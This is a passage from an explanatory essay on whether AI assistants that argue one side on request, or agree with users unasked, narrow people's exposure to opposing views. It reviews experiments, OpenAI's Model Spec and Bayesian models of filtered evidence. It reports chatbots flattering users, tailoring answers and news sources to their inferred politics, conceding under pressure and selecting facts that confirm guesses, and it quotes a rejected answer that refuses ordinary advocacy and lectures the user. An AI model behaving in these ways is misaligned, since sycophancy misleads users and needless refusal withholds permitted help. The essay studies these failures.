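Users were also worse at noticing a slant in their favour. They rated the opposing system as clearly biased against them, but their ratings of the agreeing system did not differ reliably from those of the neutral one. These users hadn't asked for a slant, so the experiment is closer to sycophancy than to one-sided requests.

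The neutral group took part earlier, so only the comparison between the agreeing and opposing systems is randomized. The difference between those two is still very large for this kind of study (an effect size of 1.19). But a session of fewer than four queries can't show whether someone who enjoyed an agreeable conversation later asks narrower questions. It also doesn't settle whether such conversations harden belief, which other experiments have tested more directly.

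### Writing a prompt and picking from a menu

The first study in the three-part project *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* examined the prompts that two samples, of 508 and 533 people, gave ChatGPT on political topics such as immigration. It found limited evidence of selective exposure, with people leaning at most slightly towards their own side, and no evidence that they avoided the other side. Garrett found a similar pattern among readers of partisan news sites, who liked agreement much more than they disliked being challenged.

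Selectivity was easier to find once people had ChatGPT responses to react to. In the second study, 970 people read ChatGPT answers that agreed with their views, disagreed with them or were balanced. They rated the answers that disagreed least credible, and seeing one made them more likely to seek information that supported their views. In the third, 495 people chose among arguments previewed in ChatGPT responses, and picked more that agreed with their views than disagreed.

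The first of these findings is closer to Sharma and colleagues' result than it looks. A score of 15 per cent, with three-quarters of queries taking neither side, could also count as limited selective exposure. Whether people type a prompt or choose from a menu may explain much of the remaining difference. It is easiest for the tenant to type just the topic, which is neutral, and she has to add words to ask for either side. A menu of arguments for and against has no neutral option, so a preference that rarely shows in her prompts would show in every choice.

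Sharma and colleagues' figures suggest how much this could matter. If neutral queries are left out and four in five of the rest agree with the user, the score is 60 per cent (80 − 20) instead of 15. A real menu would probably give a lower score, because it would also force a choice on people who didn't want to take a side. Their web group showed the same contrast between typing and choosing, with almost perfectly even queries but clicks that leaned towards the user's side.

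A menu also lets people see what they are choosing. The tenant can spot a weak or irritating argument in a preview and skip it, but when she writes a prompt she has to guess what she will get. An assistant that ends its answers with suggested follow-up questions therefore recreates some of the conditions under which people are most selective.

The two projects seem to conflict over what makes people seek agreement. With Sharma and colleagues' system, agreement led people to seek more of it, while in the ChatGPT project disagreement led them to seek it. Both could be true, but asking for agreement would narrow a person's reading in the first case and widen it in the second. If the tenant reads the case in favour of rent control and asks for more, she has seen only one side. If she reads the case against it and then asks for the case in favour, she has seen both, even if she trusts one of them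 less.

In all three studies of the ChatGPT project, people with more intellectual humility, meaning a readiness to accept that they might be wrong, were more open to information from either side. A strong wish for definite answers did not consistently predict openness.

Even people angered by an opposing view may ask a chatbot neutral questions. *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation* (Bruns, 2026) describes a study by Evelyn Jonas in which about 50 Germans who were sceptical of nuclear power watched a video promoting it, then looked into the subject with ChatGPT and any other tools they liked. The video left them angry and alarmed, and some set out to defend their beliefs. Yet about half of their first prompts were neutral, a quarter were ambivalent, and only a small share asked for arguments for or against. More than half remained neutral as the conversations went on.

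The participants said this was because they expected ChatGPT to agree with them and worded their prompts to prevent it. This suggests that some users expect sycophancy and try to work around it, though the sample was only 50 people, and they may have been especially careful because researchers were watching.

Even so, Bruns reports that participants felt more confirmed in their views and less angry after the conversations, although ChatGPT's answers were mostly ambivalent. Their view of nuclear power's benefits had improved slightly after the video, and feeling confirmed did not undo this improvement, which was still there six weeks later.

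### What people ask when nobody has set them a task

In experiments, researchers tell people to look into a political topic, which they might never otherwise do with a chatbot. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined what users had typed in 4.30 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections. WildChat holds conversations from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to their release, LMSYS-Chat comes from a site for trying and comparing models, and ShareChat contains conversations that users made public through share links. Zu used language models to sort the messages and checked the results against human judgements.

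| Collection | Conversations | Share that were political | Share of political conversations in which the user's own view was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

Zu defined politics broadly enough to include help with benefits, official forms and complaints to public agencies. Users sought information in 64.7 per cent of the nearly 249,000 political messages, asked for writing or editing in 13.0 per cent, and asked for work on an existing document, such as a summary or translation, in 11.8 per cent. In another 9.4 per cent, they expressed or asked for opinion and argument.

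These figures make it unlikely that people mainly use chatbots to argue about politics. They are weaker evidence of how often people want only one side. "Make the case for rent control" could fall under writing or under opinion and argument, which together make up 22.4 per cent of political messages, but both categories also include much else, such as letters to officials. "How does rent control protect tenants?" would count as seeking information, the largest category, which may therefore include many narrow queries. The sorting was also rough, since the human coders and the model agreed on a message's purpose only 64 per cent of the time.

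People who publish their conversations, or agree to their release, may also differ from those who want reassurance in private. The ShareChat figures show how much such selection can matter, since opinion and argument made up 25.0 per cent of ShareChat's political messages, more than double the overall share.

How often users take a stance also depends on timing. Zu compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 American presidential election for Donald Trump. The share of political conversations in which the user took a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points among American users, with no clear change elsewhere. The increase also appeared in political conversations that weren't about the election. A tenant who normally asks neutral questions about housing might therefore include her own opinion more often in the week of a vote on rent caps.

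*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the relevant requests. The researchers filtered 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of real conversations and identified about 32,100 that concerned political issues. Of these, 8,700, or 27 per cent, asked for help with writing. But the researchers were testing whether models slant their answers to neutral requests, so annotators removed any slant the users had put in. When one user asked for a positive poem about Trump's indictment, for instance, the annotators kept only the request for a poem. Someone could count the slanted requests in the original prompts, but Röttger and colleagues had no reason to.

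There is no published figure for how many political requests in real chat logs ask for only one side, or for how often the person asking already holds that side. Zu's data on visible opinions can't supply either figure, because more than nine in ten political conversations in WildChat, the largest collection, contained no sign of what the user thought.

Many one-sided requests probably have little to do with the user's beliefs. "Essay" and "paper" are among the most common formats in Röttger and colleagues' writing prompts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political issues in the Swedish election, uses similar templates from real logs. They include requests for an argumentative essay, a short thesis statement, an opinion piece, a memo, a policy brief and a list of 30 possible perspectives on an issue.

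A student writing an argumentative essay has to take a side, which a teacher may have chosen, and a policy officer drafting a brief may be defending an employer's position. A log of their requests wouldn't show these reasons. Zu recommends linking chat records to surveys and to the histories of users who consent. To explain one-sided requests, the surveys would have to ask users what they believed beforehand and why they needed the text.

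## What do assistants do when asked to argue one side?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, generally wants its models to fulfil one-sided requests, whatever the reason behind them. Tests suggest that models change their answers when people ask for one side. The evidence is more mixed on whether they also lean towards the views of users who only reveal their politics.

### Balanced by default, one-sided on request

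OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version asks models to answer from an objective point of view by default (OpenAI, 2025). On a contested question, a model should describe the significant views, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention according to how widely accepted each view is and how good its evidence is. This default is balanced but doesn't guarantee every side equal space. A model should answer according to the evidence when asked whether the Earth is flat, and should clearly say that slavery is wrong when asked whether it should be legal.

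A user can switch this default off. OpenAI wants models to fulfil most requests to argue a position from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and gives the example of a user who wants a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys. OpenAI approves an answer that begins with the human scale of low-rise streets, and rejects one that declines to help and warns that height limits could hinder sustainable growth. The tenant's request is very similar, so under these rules she should get her page on rent control without a lecture about housing supply.

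When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer gives one but first notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. Judging by these two examples, OpenAI expects a caveat when the argument defends a dictator but not when it takes a side in an ordinary planning dispute.

OpenAI says models should refuse some one-sided requests altogether, such as a pamphlet to recruit young people to the Islamic State group or a list of reasons to put Christians in camps. A disclaimer wouldn't make the pamphlet acceptable. But OpenAI doesn't consider controversy alone a reason to refuse, because it regards silence on a polarising topic as an agenda in itself.

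OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* rank rules by authority, from root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, down through system, developer and user rules to guidelines. The balanced default is a user rule, so the tenant can set it aside with a plain instruction. A company that builds a service on OpenAI's models can also set it aside, for instance by having the service answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that people who use such a service may not know about the instruction. They would then get filtered evidence without asking for it, much like the Fox viewers. OpenAI tells models not to let outside companies' settings slant ChatGPT itself in this way.

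It is harder to tell how these rules apply to narrow queries. The balanced default should still apply to "How does rent control protect tenants?", but a direct answer would cover only the protection. OpenAI also treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a kind of lying, unless someone has explicitly told the model to withhold it. By that standard, the answer might need a sentence on how rent limits affect the supply of homes. The rules leave the amount to the model's judgement, and Leung and Urminsky's results suggest that a short caveat would have little effect.

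OpenAI's rule on sycophancy is stricter. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question, and a model may respond sympathetically to the user's opinion but should not change its position just to agree. If the tenant says she favours rent control and asks whether it reduces the number of homes for rent, leaving out evidence that it does would break this rule, but would be acceptable in a page of advocacy she had requested.

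OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, most recently in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026). The new version rests on five values, including human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It also changes some defaults. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules. So OpenAI probably still expects its models to argue a side on request.

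A new OpenAI instruction, quoted by Mowshowitz, could affect how assistants do this. Under it, a model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to consequences the user has overlooked, but should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. In the tenant's case, that seems to allow the assistant to mention that economists raise objections to rent control, or to offer to explain those objections. It would not allow the assistant to decide that she needs a balanced essay and write that instead.

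Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are known as a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgement in a case like the tenant's.

### What the companies and the government test for

OpenAI's models don't always follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested them on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking was therefore both the grader and the top scorer, and it may have favoured answers like its own. With fewer than three conversations per point on average, the test also can't show much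 about any single rule, such as the one on arguing a side.

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test for political bias. According to the news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the test checks whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers only one side of a contested topic. The test has about 500 questions, according to Briefly, a site that carries extracts from the article. OpenAI drew the topics from American party platforms and "culturally salient issues", and wrote five political versions of each, some of them deliberately provocative.

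The article's writer objects that OpenAI never defines bias, and that the test is mostly about stopping particular behaviours. Those behaviours are the relevant ones for selective exposure, though. A one-sided answer to a provocative question is a slant the user hasn't requested. But a model could do very well on the test and still write the tenant her page when she asks for it.

The American government has also pressed for neutrality. In July 2025, the Trump administration signed an executive order barring "woke" AI from federal contracts and requiring AI systems that the government buys to show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". According to the article, this may explain the timing of OpenAI's test. The federal government is a very large customer, so its purchasing rules could influence the assistants that everyone else uses. But government offices regularly write one-sided documents,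 including speeches and briefs in defence of their own policies. An assistant that refused to argue any side would be little help to them, so neutrality in an assistant they could use would have to mean balance by default and equal willingness to argue either side.

To be even-handed, an assistant has to be equally willing to argue both sides and also argue them equally well. If it writes a vivid case for rent control and a weak one against it, it has complied with both requests but still favours rent control. A tester would have to request both cases and compare them.

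### Six models told to support or challenge a view

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested how much such instructions change a model's answer. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion and the French Revolution to plain facts about gravity, DNA and triangles. Each prompt opened with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified." In half of the prompts, the user then asked the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged this view. The other half contained no such instruction. Every prompt ended with a yes-or-no question and a request for a brief explanation. Six models each received every prompt ten times.

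An answer counted as obedient if it supported the side the user had asked for. A model that ignored the instructions would score 50 per cent. For example, it would always answer yes when asked whether gravity makes objects fall. That answer counts as obedient when the user wants support for the belief and disobedient when the user wants it challenged.

The actual scores ranged from 63 per cent on climate change to 84 per cent on the French Revolution. When users stated a belief but gave no instruction, the models agreed with them in 43 to 57 per cent of answers, depending on the topic, so asking for one side had a far larger effect than stating a belief.

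| Model | Followed the instruction | Went against it | Agreed with a belief the user only stated | Disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 14.0% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 17.5% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 25.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 27.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 32.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 39.7% | 51.5% | 48.3% |

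Where a row doesn't add up to 100, most of the remainder consists of answers that avoided both yes and no.

These figures overstate the instruction's effect because of the 50 per cent baseline. If some answers follow the user's instruction and the rest would be the same either way, the unchanging answers match the instruction as often as they oppose it, because each request for support is paired with a request for a challenge. Subtracting the share of answers that oppose the instruction from the share that match it therefore leaves the share that the instruction determined, which is about 70 per cent for Gemini (83.6 − 14.0) and about 19 per cent for Claude (58.6 − 39.7).

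The score measures how often a request for arguments changed the model's verdict, so Claude's low score doesn't show that it refused to argue. The user asked the model to focus on supporting reasons and then asked separately whether the belief was true. A model could give the best reasons for the belief and still honestly answer no. A low score may be what the tenant should want. She knows that the case for rent control will be one-sided when she asks for it, but if she also asks whether rent control works, she may take the answer as an honest assessment. With a model like Gemini 3 Pro, that answer would often have depended on which arguments she had requested.

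The models complied even on a question of fact, in 75 per cent of answers about whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Some of their explanations brought in spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles do add up to a different number, but this would misinform someone who wanted to know about triangles on paper. On abortion and the Second World War, the explanations often gave only arguments for the chosen answer.

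The prompts made this likely, since they called for a yes or no and only a brief explanation. Refusals to choose made up at most 11 per cent of answers for any topic or model. The experiment can't show how often the same models would have added objections when writing a full page of arguments, which is what the tenant would normally get.

### The same service for both sides

Half of the instructions were to challenge the user, and the obedience scores cover both kinds of instruction. A model that follows the instructions will argue against the tenant as well as for her. In a similar case in OpenAI's Spec, a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind. The approved answer argues for taxes, while the rejected one politely leaves the user to their opinion.

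So the tenant can get the landlords' best arguments as easily as her own side's, but only if she asks for them. Users in Sharma and colleagues' experiment rarely asked for opposing arguments. People who mostly request arguments they already agree with will mostly get those, even from an assistant that helps both sides equally.

The models also didn't always comply equally with users on both sides. On abortion, they followed 91 per cent of instructions from users who believed it was totally justified, and 66 per cent from users who believed it was totally unjustified. Adas and colleagues attribute such gaps to leanings the models picked up in training. The figures combine requests for support with requests for a challenge, so it's unclear which kind the models resisted.

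Giving the models more time to reason didn't help. The three of the six with adjustable reasoning settings scored nearly the same at medium and high effort. All six are now fairly old, and the gap between Claude and Gemini is a reason not to assume that newer models behave alike.

### When the user only mentions an opinion

Stating a belief had only a weak effect, which looks like good news about sycophancy. Adas and colleagues found no significant lean towards the user on six of the ten topics. The exceptions were climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War, where agreement ranged from 54 to 57 per cent. On the French Revolution, the models disagreed with the user more often than they agreed.

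These differences are small enough for a few odd wordings to cause them. Each topic had only eight prompts without an instruction, and the significance tests treated ten repeats of a prompt as ten separate observations. On the other hand, the method can also hide a lean. Gemini agreed with users in 50.3 per cent of answers, which looks like perfect neutrality. But it avoided a clear answer 7.6 per cent of the time, and it disagreed in only 42.1 per cent. Among its yes-or-no answers, about 54 per cent took the user's side, a lean close to that of GPT-5 Nano and Qwen, the two models in which the test did detect one. (Adas and colleagues' discussion names Claude in place of Qwen, but their own figures don't support that.)

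A yes-or-no answer also leaves out most of the ways an assistant can be sycophantic in conversation. An assistant can tell the tenant that rent control reduces the supply of homes while praising her question, hedging the finding and moving quickly on to displaced families. All of this would affect how she judged the answer, but the experiment would record only that the model had disagreed with her.

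*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of longer conversations, found much more tailoring. Researchers had language models play users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from what they said. Both chatbots adjusted how much they agreed with a user, how far they validated the user's feelings and opinions, and how confident they sounded about identical facts. They moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations.

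The share of conversations doesn't show how far the chatbots moved, and a slight softening is a much smaller problem than a reversal. Simulated users may also display their politics more consistently than real people, who mostly kept their views out of the political chats that Zu examined. The tailoring was strongest for users with extreme views, who are a minority. Still, it appeared early in the conversations, and the chatbots sometimes even encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

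The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users with different politics. This could matter more than any single answer, because an assistant that sends each camp to its own outlets would separate them before either had chosen what to read. By contrast, the Google results that Robertson and colleagues collected were nearly the same for both camps.

### Users who change the assistant's position

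People can also move an assistant away from a position it has already taken. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 266 participants each considered one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement written by a language model. Another debated the topic with a chatbot that took a position, and a third debated one that also had personal information about them.

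The participants' opinions barely changed. The chatbots' positions moved considerably more, towards those of the participants. Personal information increased both shifts, and both were most likely after a participant told a personal story.

A chatbot can shift like this without being sycophantic. A parent who describes how a tracker helped find a lost child has added relevant evidence, and a reasonable opponent might concede a point. But one story is weak evidence about what schools in general should do. If the chatbot gives up its position in response, the parent no longer has the opponent they were supposed to be debating.

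This makes it less reassuring that the tenant can always ask for the other side. Suppose she tells her assistant to argue like a landlord, then describes the rent increase that forced her sister to move. The assistant may begin to concede, and after a few more messages it may be repeating her own view. She could then believe that she had heard serious objections and answered them. The exchange might also make her next questions more one-sided, as the agreeing system did in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

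Assistants increasingly have the personal information that made the chatbots in Jiang and colleagues' experiment more pliable. In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI added guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling models to adapt to what they know about a user without generalising too far from it. An assistant that remembers the tenant's city could explain the local rent rules. It could also use what it remembers of her politics to decide which objections to leave out, and she could not easily tell.

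## How much should an argument persuade someone who asked for only one side?

An assistant could give a tenant the same page of arguments for rent control whether she asked for only one side or it left out the objections without telling her. The page should persuade her by different amounts in the two cases, because she knows how the assistant chose the arguments only if she asked for one side.

### Three arguments from a pool of ten

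A one-sided argument is filtered evidence, and how much it should persuade someone depends on how the evidence was selected. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to argue for H, the claim that rent control would help tenants in her city, which she thinks is 60 per cent likely. Ten considerations bear on H, such as eviction figures or a study from another city. Each has a 0.7 chance of favouring H if H is true, and a 0.4 chance if H is false. The assistant shows her three that favour H.

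Each of the three considerations is 1.75 times as likely if H is true as if it is false (0.7 ÷ 0.4). A reader who ignores how the assistant selected them multiplies her odds by 1.75 three times, or by 5.36 in total. Her odds rise from 1.5 to about 8, and her belief in H rises from 0.60 to 0.89. This update would be correct if the assistant had picked three considerations at random and all three had happened to favour H.

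But the assistant was looking for support, so it could write the page she asked for whenever at least three of the ten favoured H. The chance of that is 0.998 if H is true and 0.833 if H is false. The ratio is only 1.20, which raises her belief to 0.64. The page is weak evidence for H because the assistant could very likely have written it whether or not H was true.

The answer changes again if she asks for every supporting point and the assistant finds only three. She then learns that exactly three of the ten points favour H, which is far more likely if H is false. The table shows what her belief in H should be under each rule if she starts at 0.60.

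| Supporting points shown | If she ignores the selection | If the assistant stops at the number she asked for | If the assistant shows all the support there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Yudkowsky (2007) makes the same point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener could end up with almost any level of confidence that the coin favours heads, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

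Unlike coin flips, arguments differ in strength, and several may rest on the same study, so the tenant can't simply count them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a more usable rule, which is to compare the arguments with what a skilled advocate would probably have found if the evidence were evenly balanced. The tenant's belief should rise if the arguments are better than that, fall if they are worse, and stay where it was if they are about as good.

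### What the missing arguments tell her

In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. A seller with excellent test results would show them, so buyers can infer from silence that the results are less than excellent. That gives a seller with good results a reason to show them too, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker set of results, down to the worst.

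This reasoning doesn't apply to the objections missing from the tenant's page. She can't see how many there are, and the assistant left them out because she told it to. It would have done so whether they were strong or weak, so their absence isn't a sign that they are strong. She can learn more from missing support. If she asks for the best case for rent control and the page opens with a minor point about neighbourhood character, she may reasonably suspect that there was nothing better.

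In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky argued that a listener's belief should rise with each point an advocate makes and drop when the advocate stops, since stopping rules out further points. This reasoning works for a human advocate who has run out of material. An assistant usually stops because its answer has reached a normal length, and it will write ten more points if the user asks. The user can therefore learn little from the number of points and has to judge their quality.

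The tenant learns even less from the assistant's conclusion. *The Bottom Line*, the previous post in the series, imagines two box owners bidding to hire an advocate, who will argue that the winner's box contains a diamond. The advocate's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. Likewise, the assistant's conclusion that the city should adopt rent control reflects what the tenant typed.

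Brown University (2011) reports that Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow found a "weak evidence effect", in which people given weak evidence for a prediction can think it less likely than people given none. One of their questions mentioned a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car. The university calls the effect illogical, which is correct if the evidence is just one fact among many. But someone who had asked for the best evidence and received only the tax credit could reasonably lose confidence in the prediction.

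A reader can also be too suspicious of filtered evidence. If the tenant asks for the landlords' case, she could dismiss it as one-sided and learn nothing. Read the Sequences warns against this. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument probably already knows their own side's best arguments, so they can't assume that unseen support will cancel it out. The same reasoning suggests that a page for the tenant's own side should usually move her less than a page for the other side, because she has already taken much of her own side's case into account.

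### Do people allow for what they haven't seen?

To reach 0.64, a reader has to remember that the arguments on the page were selected and correct for that. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this when the selection is obvious. Students read summaries of six legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. For some cases they also read the plaintiff's arguments, and for others the defendant's. Their instructions repeatedly stated that the jurors had read both. The arguments added no new facts and were easy to guess from the summary, so a careful reader could have supplied the missing side.

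On average, students predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's. A group that read both sides predicted 11.3. In a second version, actors delivered longer arguments on video, and the gap between the two one-sided predictions grew from 2.8 votes to nearly 5.

People who saw one side were also slightly more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked everyone for a range they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number of votes. The average range was 10.4 votes wide after one side and 11.1 after both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when their information is consistent, as one side's story usually is. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which is when a person most needs to hear both.

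One extra question greatly reduced the bias. Before making their predictions, half of another 149 students rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be. The gap was 2.7 votes in this group and 7.1 in the group that predicted without rating. Those who gave ratings expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. This suggests that the other students' bias came more from failing to think about the missing side than from underrating it.

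The economist Benjamin Enke's experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) is closer to using a chatbot, because the source chose its information to fit what the participant had just said. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

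In one round, the first number was 150, so most people guessed high. The computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110, and hid 50 and 90. The four visible numbers average 130. Anyone who remembered the rule could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100 and so averaged about 70, which gives an estimate of 110 for the average of all six. A control group saw two 70s in place of the hidden numbers, and its median answer was 110. The median among those who saw only the selected numbers was 120.

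Enke estimated each participant's usual method and found that 60 per cent were best described as either correcting fully for the hidden numbers or ignoring them altogether, so that halfway figure doesn't describe most participants. Feedback on six earlier rounds didn't reduce the neglect, but an on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut it by about half. People also neglected the hidden numbers more when the arithmetic was harder, even though working out what was missing was no more difficult.

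If readers of one-sided arguments behave similarly, some will end up near 0.64 and others near 0.89, so an average of about 0.77 could describe almost nobody. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from other players' results.

In both Brenner's and Enke's experiments, the researchers chose to show participants only some of the evidence. The tenant asks for one side herself, which may help her remember that the other is missing. She also cares about the outcome, which may make her less willing to correct for the missing side. Still, the participants also knew they were seeing only part of the evidence, and many of them didn't take that into account.

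### When nobody asked for the slant

People who don't know that evidence is filtered can't correct for the filtering. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world. The user tells the assistant which hypothesis she favours. A sycophantic assistant replies with examples that would be typical if that hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would reply with examples from the world, and with enough of those she would find the truth.

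Her belief in a hypothesis h is p(h | d₀) before the reply and p(h | d₀, d₁) after she sees an example d₁. Batista and Griffiths prove that p(h | d₀, d₁), averaged over all the replies she might get, equals p(h | d₀). This is because the hypothesis she mentions comes from her own beliefs and the example comes from that hypothesis, so the replies follow exactly the pattern she already expected. Users as a group therefore get no closer to the truth.

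Each user still becomes more certain. If 100 users all start out 60 per cent confident in H, their average belief will stay at about 60 per cent however long they talk. But after long conversations, about 60 of them will be nearly certain that H is true and about 40 nearly certain that it is false. This would be hard to spot in a study that reported only average beliefs.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of Wason's number puzzle. The rule this time was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence that fitted the true rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The groups differed in how GPT-5.1 chose its sequences.

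| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed model performed much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those using the uninstructed model. Most of them still didn't find it, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers. In a fifth group, the AI praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions on which sequences to choose, and 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule.

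Sequences chosen to contradict a guess helped less than random ones, and their advantage over confirming sequences could be due to chance (p = 0.143). One possible reason is that the contradicting sequences were still too regular. For example, 2, 8, 14 disproves "increases by 2" but fits "increases by equal steps".

In the random group, 16.1 per cent of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. Even if all the dropouts in the random group had failed, about 25 per cent of that group would have found the rule. The task was also abstract, and the median participant finished in under six minutes, so it provides little evidence about firmly held political views.

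People were misled here because they assumed the sequences were a fair sample. Someone who had asked for sequences that fitted her guess would have had no reason to become more confident when she got them.

### Users who suspect a slant

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when users do suspect something. They simulated a perfectly rational user who begins undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of the two, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports, or invents, the piece that best supports what she just said.

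Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. This happened half the time when the user trusted a chatbot that was always sycophantic and could invent evidence. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but didn't remove the effect, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to report.

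They then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. She was misled far less. When sycophantic replies were very common, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot, so the remaining danger came mostly from moderate levels of sycophancy. A chatbot that selected true facts misled this wary user more often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect than invention.

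The remaining danger to a rational user must be small if her assumptions are correct. If she starts undecided, she can reach 99 per cent certainty in a false claim in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. If it happened more often, her probabilities would be wrong. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny increase matters across a billion users. Their result for warned users shows that some harm remains even when users reason perfectly, but not how much comes from the ordinary failures of attention that Brenner and Enke found.

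A user who already knows how slanted an assistant tends to be can better correct for the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, propose a model of such users to explain why, in an experiment, sycophantic advice brought opposed people's choices closer together. In the model, two users lean in opposite directions on a question with a numerical answer. The assistant has some real information about the answer, but shifts what it tells each user towards that user's side by an amount β. Users know the average shift, β̄, and subtract it before they update their beliefs.

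The gap between the two users changes by w[2(β − β̄) − Δ], where β is the actual shift, β̄ is the shift they expect, Δ is their initial gap, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give the advice. Suppose they start 4 points apart, give the advice a weight of 0.5, and correctly expect a shift of 1 point. The gap then changes by 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2, leaving them 2 points apart. If they expect no shift, it changes by 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1, leaving them 3 points apart. The advice drives them further apart only if the actual shift exceeds the expected shift by more than half the initial gap, which is 2 points in this example.

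In this model, a slant that users expect does no harm on average, and only the unexpected part pushes them towards their own side. This requires users to know the usual slant and remember to correct for it, and the assistant to convey useful information despite the slant. Users should give almost no weight to advice from an assistant with nothing to add, and a page written purely to argue one side may add almost nothing.

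### Why a request should help, and when it won't

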